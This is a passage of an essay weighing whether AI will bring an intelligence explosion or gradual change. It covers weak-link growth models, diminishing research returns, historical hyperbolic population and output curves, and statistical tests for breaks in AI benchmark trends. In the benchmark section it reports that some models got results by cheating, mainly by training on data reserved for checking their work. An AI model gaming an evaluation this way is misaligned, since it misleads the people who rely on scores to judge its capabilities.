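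However, the bottom row of the table fits less well with gradual change. Increasing automation from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling from 10 to 100. Overall gains are therefore modest for most of the process, and then the last few steps produce a huge one. So the arithmetic is an argument for delay, but whether the eventual change is gradual depends on how quickly those last steps are automated.

### Weak links in a whole economy

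Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to economic growth. In their model, producing anything takes many tasks. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. A restaurant with an endless supply of cooked meals and two waiters can serve only as many tables as the waiters can manage. Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, assume that σ is well below 1. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is then negative, so a task that becomes infinitely plentiful contributes a term of zero to the sum. If every task but one became infinitely plentiful, output would equal the amount of the remaining task.

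At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so 1/Y is the sum of the 1/Yᵢ, just as the time a job takes is the sum of the times its steps take. The speed-up formula then applies to the whole economy, with s as a task's share of total spending. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would raise output by only about 2%, or somewhat more if programmers moved to other useful work.

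In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines compete for each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the gain comes only later, as machines keep improving quickly and people do not. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth left over after subtracting growth in labour and capital. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", and they label the paper preliminary.

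The model's projections assume that the production of new ideas is automated too, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. Growth then accelerates for at least 50 years. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes hyperbolic and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This explosion requires machines to take over the last weak links in both research and production.

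The same model gives an almost unnoticeable change or an explosion, depending on how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti consider even the explosion notably slow, but it may not feel slow to people living through it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than the model allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links.

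### When ideas get harder to find

The other main argument for gradual change is that discoveries use up the easy problems. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) using research productivity, the growth rate that a given amount of research produces. Their most famous example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports their finding that the doublings continued from 1971 to 2014 but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so keeping up the same pace took about 18 times as much research by the end.

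I don't think this figure rules out an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as if it did. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while an eighteen-fold increase in research is a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, or an r of about 5 in the terms Eth and Davidson use for AI software, far above the threshold of 1. Research productivity can fall steeply while progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

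Chips never took off in that way because people, not transistors, did the research, and the number of researchers grew at an ordinary pace. Even if AI systems took over the design of chips, somebody would still have to build the factories. The figure also comes from an unusually successful industry. Thorstad's other examples look much worse. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one per billion in the 2000s. The Bloom paper establishes that steady progress takes more and more effort, but it can't show whether AI will supply that effort quickly enough.

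The philosopher Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI might reach roughly human intelligence, but he objects to the growth rates the hypothesis assumes. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence, and he doubts that its defenders have any.

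Besides ideas getting harder to find, he points to weak links and physical limits. Transistors on the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also warns that rapid growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations instead expects population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

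His most original argument is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. This argument depends heavily on the choice of measure. In chess, for instance, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and neither is the "true" measure of how intelligence grows.

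Thorstad also disputes the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a more intelligent designer will produce a proportionately more intelligent system. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing differed only a little from an average person, yet he could design a computer and the average person could not. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that the example doesn't separate intelligence from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

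I find this argument persuasive against an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but less so against the GovAI paper's claim that years of progress might happen in months. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge", and one such jump could be enough to change society greatly.

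### Doing the slow step, or avoiding it

A step in a process stops being a weak link if AI learns to do it or makes it unnecessary. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, made that work unnecessary for many purposes by predicting the shape from the protein's sequence. Calculations that assume a fixed list of steps would have missed this possibility. Similarly, entrepreneurs could start new firms built around AI instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise.

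Defenders of the gradual view can reasonably reply that AlphaFold learned from protein structures scientists had measured over decades, so the slow work had already been done, and that most fields have no such stock of data. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that AI would have to acquire much of the most valuable knowledge through experiments on people and organisations, such as tests of drugs or economic policies, and that societies will limit how many of those experiments are run. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, so AI has to learn it again in each firm. And as machines take over some tasks, those tasks become cheap and people move to others, including some that don't exist yet, so the tasks that matter keep shifting towards those that are still hard to automate.

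These answers are strongest for hospitals, schools and governments, and much weaker for the companies that build AI. Most of what slows diffusion elsewhere is missing at these companies, because the people who invent a new method also turn it into a tool, use it themselves and can reorganise their teams around it the following week. Their work is largely digital, and until recently few regulators took much interest in it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. That growth may well take longer than predicted, but the 40 years it took to electrify factories is poor evidence against the forecast, because AI companies can use what they invent with little delay.

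Narayanan replies that more activity may not mean more progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed. He calls this the "production-progress paradox" and suspects that AI will make it worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models will tend to have the same ideas. His team also found in experiments that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement when they did open-ended research, but he doesn't rest his case on that, since those weaknesses might soon disappear. He also argues that even if a company's AI could improve itself, the bottlenecks would lie outside the company.

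The case for gradual change is stronger for AI's benefits, which have to pass through the outside world to reach anyone, than for its harms. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption, and weak links may also help attackers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software could still attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The benefits of AI could therefore take decades to arrive while the dangers arrive much sooner.

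The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the coming change but not its direction. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, and superintelligence more uneven, but he thinks responsible sceptics still have to plan for the chance that the enthusiasts are right.

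Narayanan seems to agree about one case, AI that builds its successors with no people involved. He regards the human bottleneck as a good thing because whenever people have to step in, they can notice a problem and stop. This closed loop would remove those chances. He considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses, which puts him surprisingly close to Amodei, whose proposed waiting period would slow the same loop.

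## The case that the whole modern era is the exception

People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slow diffusion mostly agree that it is normal for the economy to grow by a few per cent a year and for new technology to arrive at a pace most people can keep up with. A third view is that such growth is itself a break with the past, and that it would be strange if it lasted.

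In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares two logarithmic charts of world output. On the chart that begins in 1950, the line is nearly straight, and continued steady growth seems the obvious forecast. On the chart that begins in 5000 BC, the line gets steeper and steeper, which means the growth rate itself has risen. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Karnofsky thinks we should therefore be ready for growth to stagnate, explode or collapse.

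### Why growth at today's rate must end

Suppose the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year. It doubles every 35 years, so 8,200 years contain about 234 doublings, and output multiplies by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky gets that figure by dividing a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, in which an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a factor of 10^200 over ten thousand years.

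Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* discusses at length the objection that economic value isn't made of atoms, since a good song needs no more matter than a bad one. His original essay already allows that some technology might let each atom support many economies the size of today's, which would keep growth at 2%, but says this would transform life far more than anything in history has.

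The calculation shows that 2% growth must slow, stop or end in disaster within about 8,200 years, but not that this will happen soon. If we knew only that the present rate would end in one of the next 82 centuries, the chance of its ending in the next hundred years would be about 1.2%. Growth could also fade so gradually that no generation noticed. Karnofsky's firmest conclusion is that this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing ever, which is about growth, not how much influence people now have over the future. To predict when the present rate will end, we need some idea of why growth sped up.

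### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Michael Kremer. A larger population should have more ideas, and everyone can benefit from each of them, because any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a physical object such as a plough. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. More people have more ideas, which produce more food, which supports more people. The model predicts that for most of history the population's growth rate was proportional to its size.

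He tested this with estimates that go back a million years. The economist Brad DeLong lists many of them in a paper on the Equitable Growth website, and they imply these growth rates:

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.00035% | 200,000 years |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 570 years |
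| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% | 140 years |
| 1850–1950 | 1.2 billion | 0.73% | 94 years |
| 1950–2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% | 40 years |

Growth does speed up as the population gets larger, although the first millennium AD is a long exception.

If Y is the size of the population or the economy, a single equation describes this pattern:

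dY/dt = a · Y^(1 + b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a · Y^b. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever Y does, as in Kremer's prediction. For any b above 0 the solution is

Y(t) = [a · b · (T − t)]^(−1/b)

which is hyperbolic growth, and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, so with b at 1 it takes half as long.

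Kremer also used a test that doesn't depend on when growth happened in the distant past. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If population drives invention, the regions that began with more people should have advanced faster during their thousands of years apart, and they did. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

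### Friday, 13 November 2026

The population curve that Thorstad cites as an example of rapid growth that stopped is much older than Kremer's work. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* in 1960. They noted that when fruit flies multiply in a milk bottle, they compete for food and their growth levels off. People can communicate, so the authors suggested that a larger population might cooperate better against nature and grow faster. They fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found

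N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent corresponds to a b of almost exactly 1. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, which was a Friday and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The authors gave a margin of error of five and a half years and were plainly enjoying themselves. They assured readers that technology would keep their great-great-grandchildren from starving, and that the crowd would squeeze them to death instead. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

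The formula held up well for decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?", from 1975, and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", from 1987. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion. The population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway from the paper to the predicted doomsday, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. According to the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, the population and the formula diverged around 2000.

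The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that population grew faster than exponentially until about 1970, when the rate peaked at 2.1% a year. The rate then fell, although the formula required it to keep rising. When Umpleby's article appeared in 1987, the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. The population stayed above the predicted level for a few more years only because it had already built up a lead.

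The formula gave a world population of 205 billion for January 2026. In November 2026, the predicted month of doomsday, the actual population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

### How the loop broke

Kremer's loop depends on extra output making the population grow faster. In the twentieth century this stopped happening, although the population kept growing. As countries became richer, parents had fewer children and spent more on each child's education. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

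Income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily. In the United States it has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. This may be because ideas get harder to find, in which case an exponentially growing population can support exponential growth but not faster growth. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* and concludes that steady growth since 1880 is compatible with acceleration over the previous ten thousand years.

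If that is right, the steady growth of the past century may not last, because it depended on a growing supply of researchers and birth rates have continued to fall. Growth could slow for lack of people to find new ideas, or speed up if something other than people found them.

### Roodman's curve

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to project the long acceleration forward. It uses gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) instead of population. The series begins in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends in 2019 at $74 trillion, with all amounts in 1990 dollars.

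Roodman adds randomness to the hyperbolic equation, using mathematics that economists developed to price stock options. In his model, a plague or an early invention can alter everything that comes later. When he ran the fitted model 20 times from 10,000 BC, one simulated economy exploded by 3000 BC, and others still hadn't by AD 5000. The actual series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a much larger set of simulations.

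*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, estimates b at 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. Starting from 2019 output, the model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes.

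Those odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman has evidence that it is wrong in important ways. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to some date and compared its predictions with the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, so growth in the nineteenth century seems to have broken with the earlier pattern. But since 1990, output has been consistently low compared with the predictions.

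The gap has probably widened since he wrote. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate at time t is 1 / (b · (T − t)). With Roodman's b and an end date T of 2047, the formula gives 6.7% for 2020 and 8.7% for 2026, but the world economy now grows by only about 3% a year. The same kind of gap appeared with the population curve in the 1980s. If we instead start from the last actual doubling, which took 19 years, and shorten each later one by Roodman's factor, the curve reaches infinity around 2060, but only if acceleration resumes at once.

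Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, for much the same reason as Ord: his equations leave out the time inventions take to spread. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up faster than nature replaces them, output exploded and then collapsed. He interprets this as a sign that growth is unstable and could rise or fall sharply. He also points out that the usual economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or the workforce grows at a fixed rate, which nothing in the model explains. When he allowed output to affect every input, including technology, steady growth almost never occurred.

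That is a good reason not to treat steady growth as a law of nature. It is a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because people's choices about having children have already broken one part of this system in a way the equations didn't predict.

### One curve or a few jumps

Hanson (2000) instead describes the same history as a sequence of exponential "growth modes", each with a fixed doubling time. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. On this reading, growth jumped to a new rate twice rather than accelerating smoothly.

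He then asked what another jump would look like. The move to farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of more than 250, and the move to industry by a factor of about 60. Similar jumps from 15 years would give a doubling time of between three weeks and three months. An earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), gave a range of one month to four years and suggested that the change might come within about 50 years. With only two jumps to learn from, the numbers inevitably depend heavily on how one fits the past.

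If growth accelerates smoothly because of a feedback loop, we should expect an explosion whenever the loop is working, but if growth jumps, each jump needs its own cause and past growth doesn't build steadily towards the next one. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data are too poor to tell the two apart. The case for a smooth curve depends on growth having sped up during the farming era, well before the Industrial Revolution, and for most of that time nobody counted the world's population. Historians have often filled the gaps with assumptions about how populations grow, so a curve fitted to their estimates may partly reflect those assumptions.

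The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1500 depends on the estimate for AD 1. The table's figure of 170 million implies that the population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1, 50% more than the table gives, growth slowed from 0.042% a year in the earlier period to 0.034% in the later one. Estimates of 250 million or more for that date are quite common. The formula from 1960 gives 95 million for the same year.

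The older numbers are less reliable. Kremer took his earliest ones from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, and Hanson replaced them because the article cited no sources and was never peer reviewed. Estimates of ancient output involve further guesswork, since they usually come from multiplying population by an assumed income.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's argument, Roodman concedes that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may provide no more insight than talking the question through, but he still defends building a complete model. Any theory's curve fits the data if one attributes every miss to random error. Roodman's model includes the randomness, so it can fail a test, and it did when he compared it with the nineteenth century. That failure is some evidence for the view that growth jumps.

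Karnofsky replies in *A note on historical economic growth* that jumps are hardly more reassuring, because if growth has moved to a faster mode before, it might do so again. How likely this is depends on how one measures time. Two jumps in about twelve thousand years make another in any given century look improbable, but a jump looks nearly due if time is measured in doublings of output. In Roodman's series, output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BC and 1820, and between six and seven more times by 2019. Hanson in effect counts doublings, because his forecast assumes that the economy grows by a similar factor in each mode. Two jumps are too few to show whether years or doublings are the better measure.

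Garfinkel's objection weakens the case for a smooth curve that leads to an explosion, but growth since about 1800 is exceptional either way. No plausible error in the estimates for AD 1 could bring the farming era's estimated growth rate close to the modern one. What will follow this period of growth is uncertain.

### Workers that an economy can build

The argument about AI doesn't need ancient data. It starts from a standard equation for output:

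Y = A · K^α · L^(1 − α)

Here A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1, often about 0.3. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. With α at 0.3, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 23%, because there are no extra workers to run the additional machines. Saving lets a country build more machines, but it doesn't add workers.

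If AI systems and robots could do everything that workers do, labour would become one more kind of capital, and the equation would shrink to Y = A · K. If the economy reinvested a share s of its output, capital and output would both grow at a rate of s · A, ignoring wear and tear. Suppose a quarter of output goes into new capital, and each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output per year. The economy then grows by about 8% a year, or about 17% if technology becomes twice as good. Every advance in technology would raise the growth rate permanently, whereas with a fixed human workforce it mostly raises the level of output.

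The AI workers could also do research, which would complete Kremer's loop again. More AI workers would produce more ideas, which would raise output and allow still more AI workers. The speed of human reproduction would no longer limit growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines can replace human labour. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth "explosive" when gross world product rises by more than 30% a year, enough to double it in less than three years. He argues that output accelerated in the past because societies could expand their labour, capital and technology together, and AI might make this possible again.

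This loop has to pass through mines, power stations and factories, so it is probably slower than the one in the software models of Ord, Eth and Davidson, where AI improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. But it could keep going after the easy software improvements had run out, because the economy would build more chips.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia, three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model an economy in which doing a task with machines produces data that make machines better at that task and sometimes at others. The outcome depends heavily on whether the economy can build more machines. If the stock of machines stays fixed, automation may start quickly but slows down, and people keep doing a shrinking set of tasks for a very long time. If the stock can grow, output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date, even when tasks are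 strongly complementary. Wages stop rising in the long run.

The result assumes much of what sceptics dispute, so it may not answer the objection about weak links. In the model, machines can replace people in every task once they are productive enough, and more data always make them more productive. But if customers insist on a human teacher or the law requires a human judge, machines will never take over some tasks, and those tasks can hold back the rest. The date may also be very distant, even if it is finite.

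Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. In one, AI raises world output by a total of about 1.25% over ten years. In another, annual growth rises from 2% to 18% by 2045, fast enough to double the economy about every four years. Growth that fast would be unprecedented in recorded history but still below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

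## How to tell a break from a continuing trend

Most claims of unprecedented change come with a chart that gets very steep at the end. Every exponential does that, so the chart alone settles little. These six steps work for any such claim, whether it is about AI, biotechnology or the economy:

1. Choose the measure before looking at the data.
2. Compare periods of equal length on that measure.
3. Name the rival curve, such as the old trend continuing or an S-curve about to level off.
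4. Check whether the measure itself has changed.
5. Look for the cause.
6. State what should happen next if the claim is true, and what would count against it.

A recent claim about AI makes a good test case. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 AI models plan research experiments. Each model had 40 hours on one chip to get the best result it could on each of eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The main measure, the "compute multiplier", is how many times as much chip time human experts need to reach the same result as the model did. For the best models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

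### Same runs, different answers

Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how long it took. These scores, measured relative to the experts, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change of pace. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, matched the experts in less than half their chip time, but its final scores were only 14% higher. These two figures are compatible because late in a project even a slightly better result tends to take a lot more work, so a small lead in quality can correspond to a large saving in time. Whether progress appears to break dramatically or continue steadily therefore depends on which measure is quoted.

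Broader claims leave even more room for choice. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, written at an American think tank in the mid-2010s, compared the usual measures of technological change and found that they gave different results. Processing power was growing exponentially and patents much more slowly, while economic growth was lacklustre. Each measure is also flawed. For example, a patent may cover a microchip or something worthless, and extra processing power may add a lot of economic value or hardly any. The best protection is to choose a measure that matches the claim before knowing which one gives the most dramatic result.

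Even steady doubling makes the latest gains the largest, so it is fairer to count the doublings in each of two equal periods. The break in Jaffe and Sherburn's data coincides with the release of the model GPT-5.2. In the nine months or so before that, the best compute multiplier rose from 0.07 to 0.12, less than one doubling. In the nine months after, it rose from 0.28 to 2.3, or three doublings. But GPT-5.2 itself moved the record from 0.12 to 0.28. If its gain belongs to the earlier period, the comparison is two doublings against three, which is much less striking. Single models make poor end points, so it is better to use a test that uses all the data.

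### Exponential or S-curve

The usual rival to an exponential is a logistic curve. Suppose several quantities start at 1 and grow at a continuous rate of 50% a year, but some have a ceiling. The exponential is e^(0.5t), and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 is

y(t) = 100 / (1 + 99 · e^(−0.5t))

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
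| 8 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 35.5 |
| 12 | 403 | 288 | 80 |

After four years, the logistic curve, which has a ceiling of 100, is only 6% below the exponential, and many measurements have larger errors than that. A forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, which makes the difference even harder to detect. A different exponential, growing at 48.5% a year, matches the logistic curve exactly at the start and at year four, and is never more than 1.5% away in between. By year eight, this exponential has reached 48 and the logistic curve only 35.5.

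Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens. A logistic curve follows the equation

y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where y′ is the speed of growth, k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, so early data reveal k but almost nothing about L. The problem is worse if the slowdown starts late. If growth is purely exponential until y reaches half the ceiling, even perfect data from before that point contain no information about where the ceiling is.

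People who fit S-curves to early data also tend to place the turning point near the present. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a curve to it at successive dates, the estimated turning point moved forward with the forecast date until the actual turning point arrived. Forecasters made similar mistakes with Covid-19. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted 14.12 million total infections worldwide, and by September 2021 the true number was already at least ten times that.

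The same argument is now going on about AI. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human if the model completes it 50% of the time. METR found exponential growth, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to its data and put the turning point, after which growth slows, in June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Their curve levels off at twice its height at that point. METR has since measured horizons several times as long as those of mid-2025, so the curve's predicted limit was wrong.

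Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic language models by another for the newer skill of step-by-step reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. METR's test is now poorly suited to checking which forecast is right. By May 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), it contained only a few tasks that the best models couldn't do.

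Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and accept that data alone can't rule out either curve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known believers in an approaching singularity, also thinks that each technology eventually levels off. But he expects a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, to add up to exponential growth overall, as Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*. Ge and colleagues' model is very similar, because its growth also looks roughly exponential for as long as breakthroughs keep coming. Whether the next breakthrough will come in time depends on research, and can't be predicted from a curve fitted to past scores.

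### Testing for a change of pace

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow described a test of whether a relationship changed at a particular date. To apply it to a growth trend, one first fits a single straight line to the data on a logarithmic axis. One then fits separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether they fit better by more than luck would explain. If S₁ is the sum of the squared errors with one line, S₂ is the sum with two lines, and n is the number of data points, the test statistic is

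F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit divided by two, because the second line adds two numbers, its level and its slope. The denominator is roughly the size of the remaining errors. A large F means that the second line improves the fit enough to justify including it.

The test assumes that the date was chosen in advance. People more often look for the place where the data seem to bend and test that date, and with enough dates to choose from, one will often look like a break by chance. For Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of final quality, the largest F was 7.2, again in December 2025. With 17 models in the fit, an F that large at a date fixed in advance would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Jaffe and Sherburn had tried every release date with at least three models on each side, so they generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and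 searched each of them in the same way. About 12% of these series had an F of 7.2 or more, which is too many to claim a break.

The compute multiplier passed the same test with an F of 26.5, which the artificial series reached less than 0.1% of the time. Jaffe and Sherburn also let the break date vary when they calculated the uncertainty in the new doubling time, which widened the range from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months. So the acceleration on this measure is probably real, although its size is uncertain. The result doesn't prove that anything sudden happened in December, because a single straight line would also fit a gradually steepening curve badly.

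For longer records, economists often use a method published by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron in 1998, which allows for several breaks at unknown dates. It finds the dates that leave the smallest errors, and accepts another break only if the improvement is larger than such a search would usually produce by chance. It also gives a margin of error for each date. The method needs enough data points between breaks, which AI records of a few years rarely have.

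A simpler search can raise many false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability score and looked for the date when the trend bent most. In simulations where progress never accelerated, this procedure still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report one when progress had accelerated as when it had not. In the real data, it found that progress roughly doubled in speed in April 2024, which is worth investigating but is fairly weak evidence by itself.

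The choice of baseline can also hide a real acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considers a warning threshold for any model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. If the speed of progress doubled every year and the trend were always last year's speed, progress would never be more than twice as fast as trend. After three years, progress would be eight times as fast as at the start but would never have set off the warning. The paper therefore recommends taking the baseline from a fixed period.

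### When the ruler changes

All these tests rely on a score meaning the same thing throughout the record. Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to evaluate AI systems, often change in meaning over time.

Scores can't go above 100%, so progress on any one benchmark eventually flattens even if AI keeps improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that most recent benchmarks saturate this way within one to two years. Scores on a new, harder benchmark then start near zero, and their rise over the first few years can look like a take-off.

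Scores can also rise because the questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason. They also discard results that a model got by cheating, most often by training on data reserved for checking its work. Because the tasks are secret, outsiders can't examine them.

Changes to a benchmark's tasks can affect its results. Opus 5.5 and another model refused to do one of the eight tasks, so averaging all the scores would have compared them with experts on a different set of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn rescored everyone on the other seven and found little change, with a multiplier of 2.25 for Opus 5.5 instead of 2.3. But when they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, as often happens in real research, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half. Both fell by a similar proportion, so the benchmark may exaggerate how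 good AI is without exaggerating how quickly it is improving. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two models and four tasks.

Capability indices avoid saturation by combining many benchmarks, but their points have no natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. On its scale, the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 points a year. It also estimates that each extra point multiplies a model's time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. The same progress is therefore linear in points but exponential in time horizon, which doubles about every four months. Changing the scale like this can create or remove a gradual bend. A sharp kink is more reliable, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the kink by the same factor.

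### Sudden jumps in past technologies

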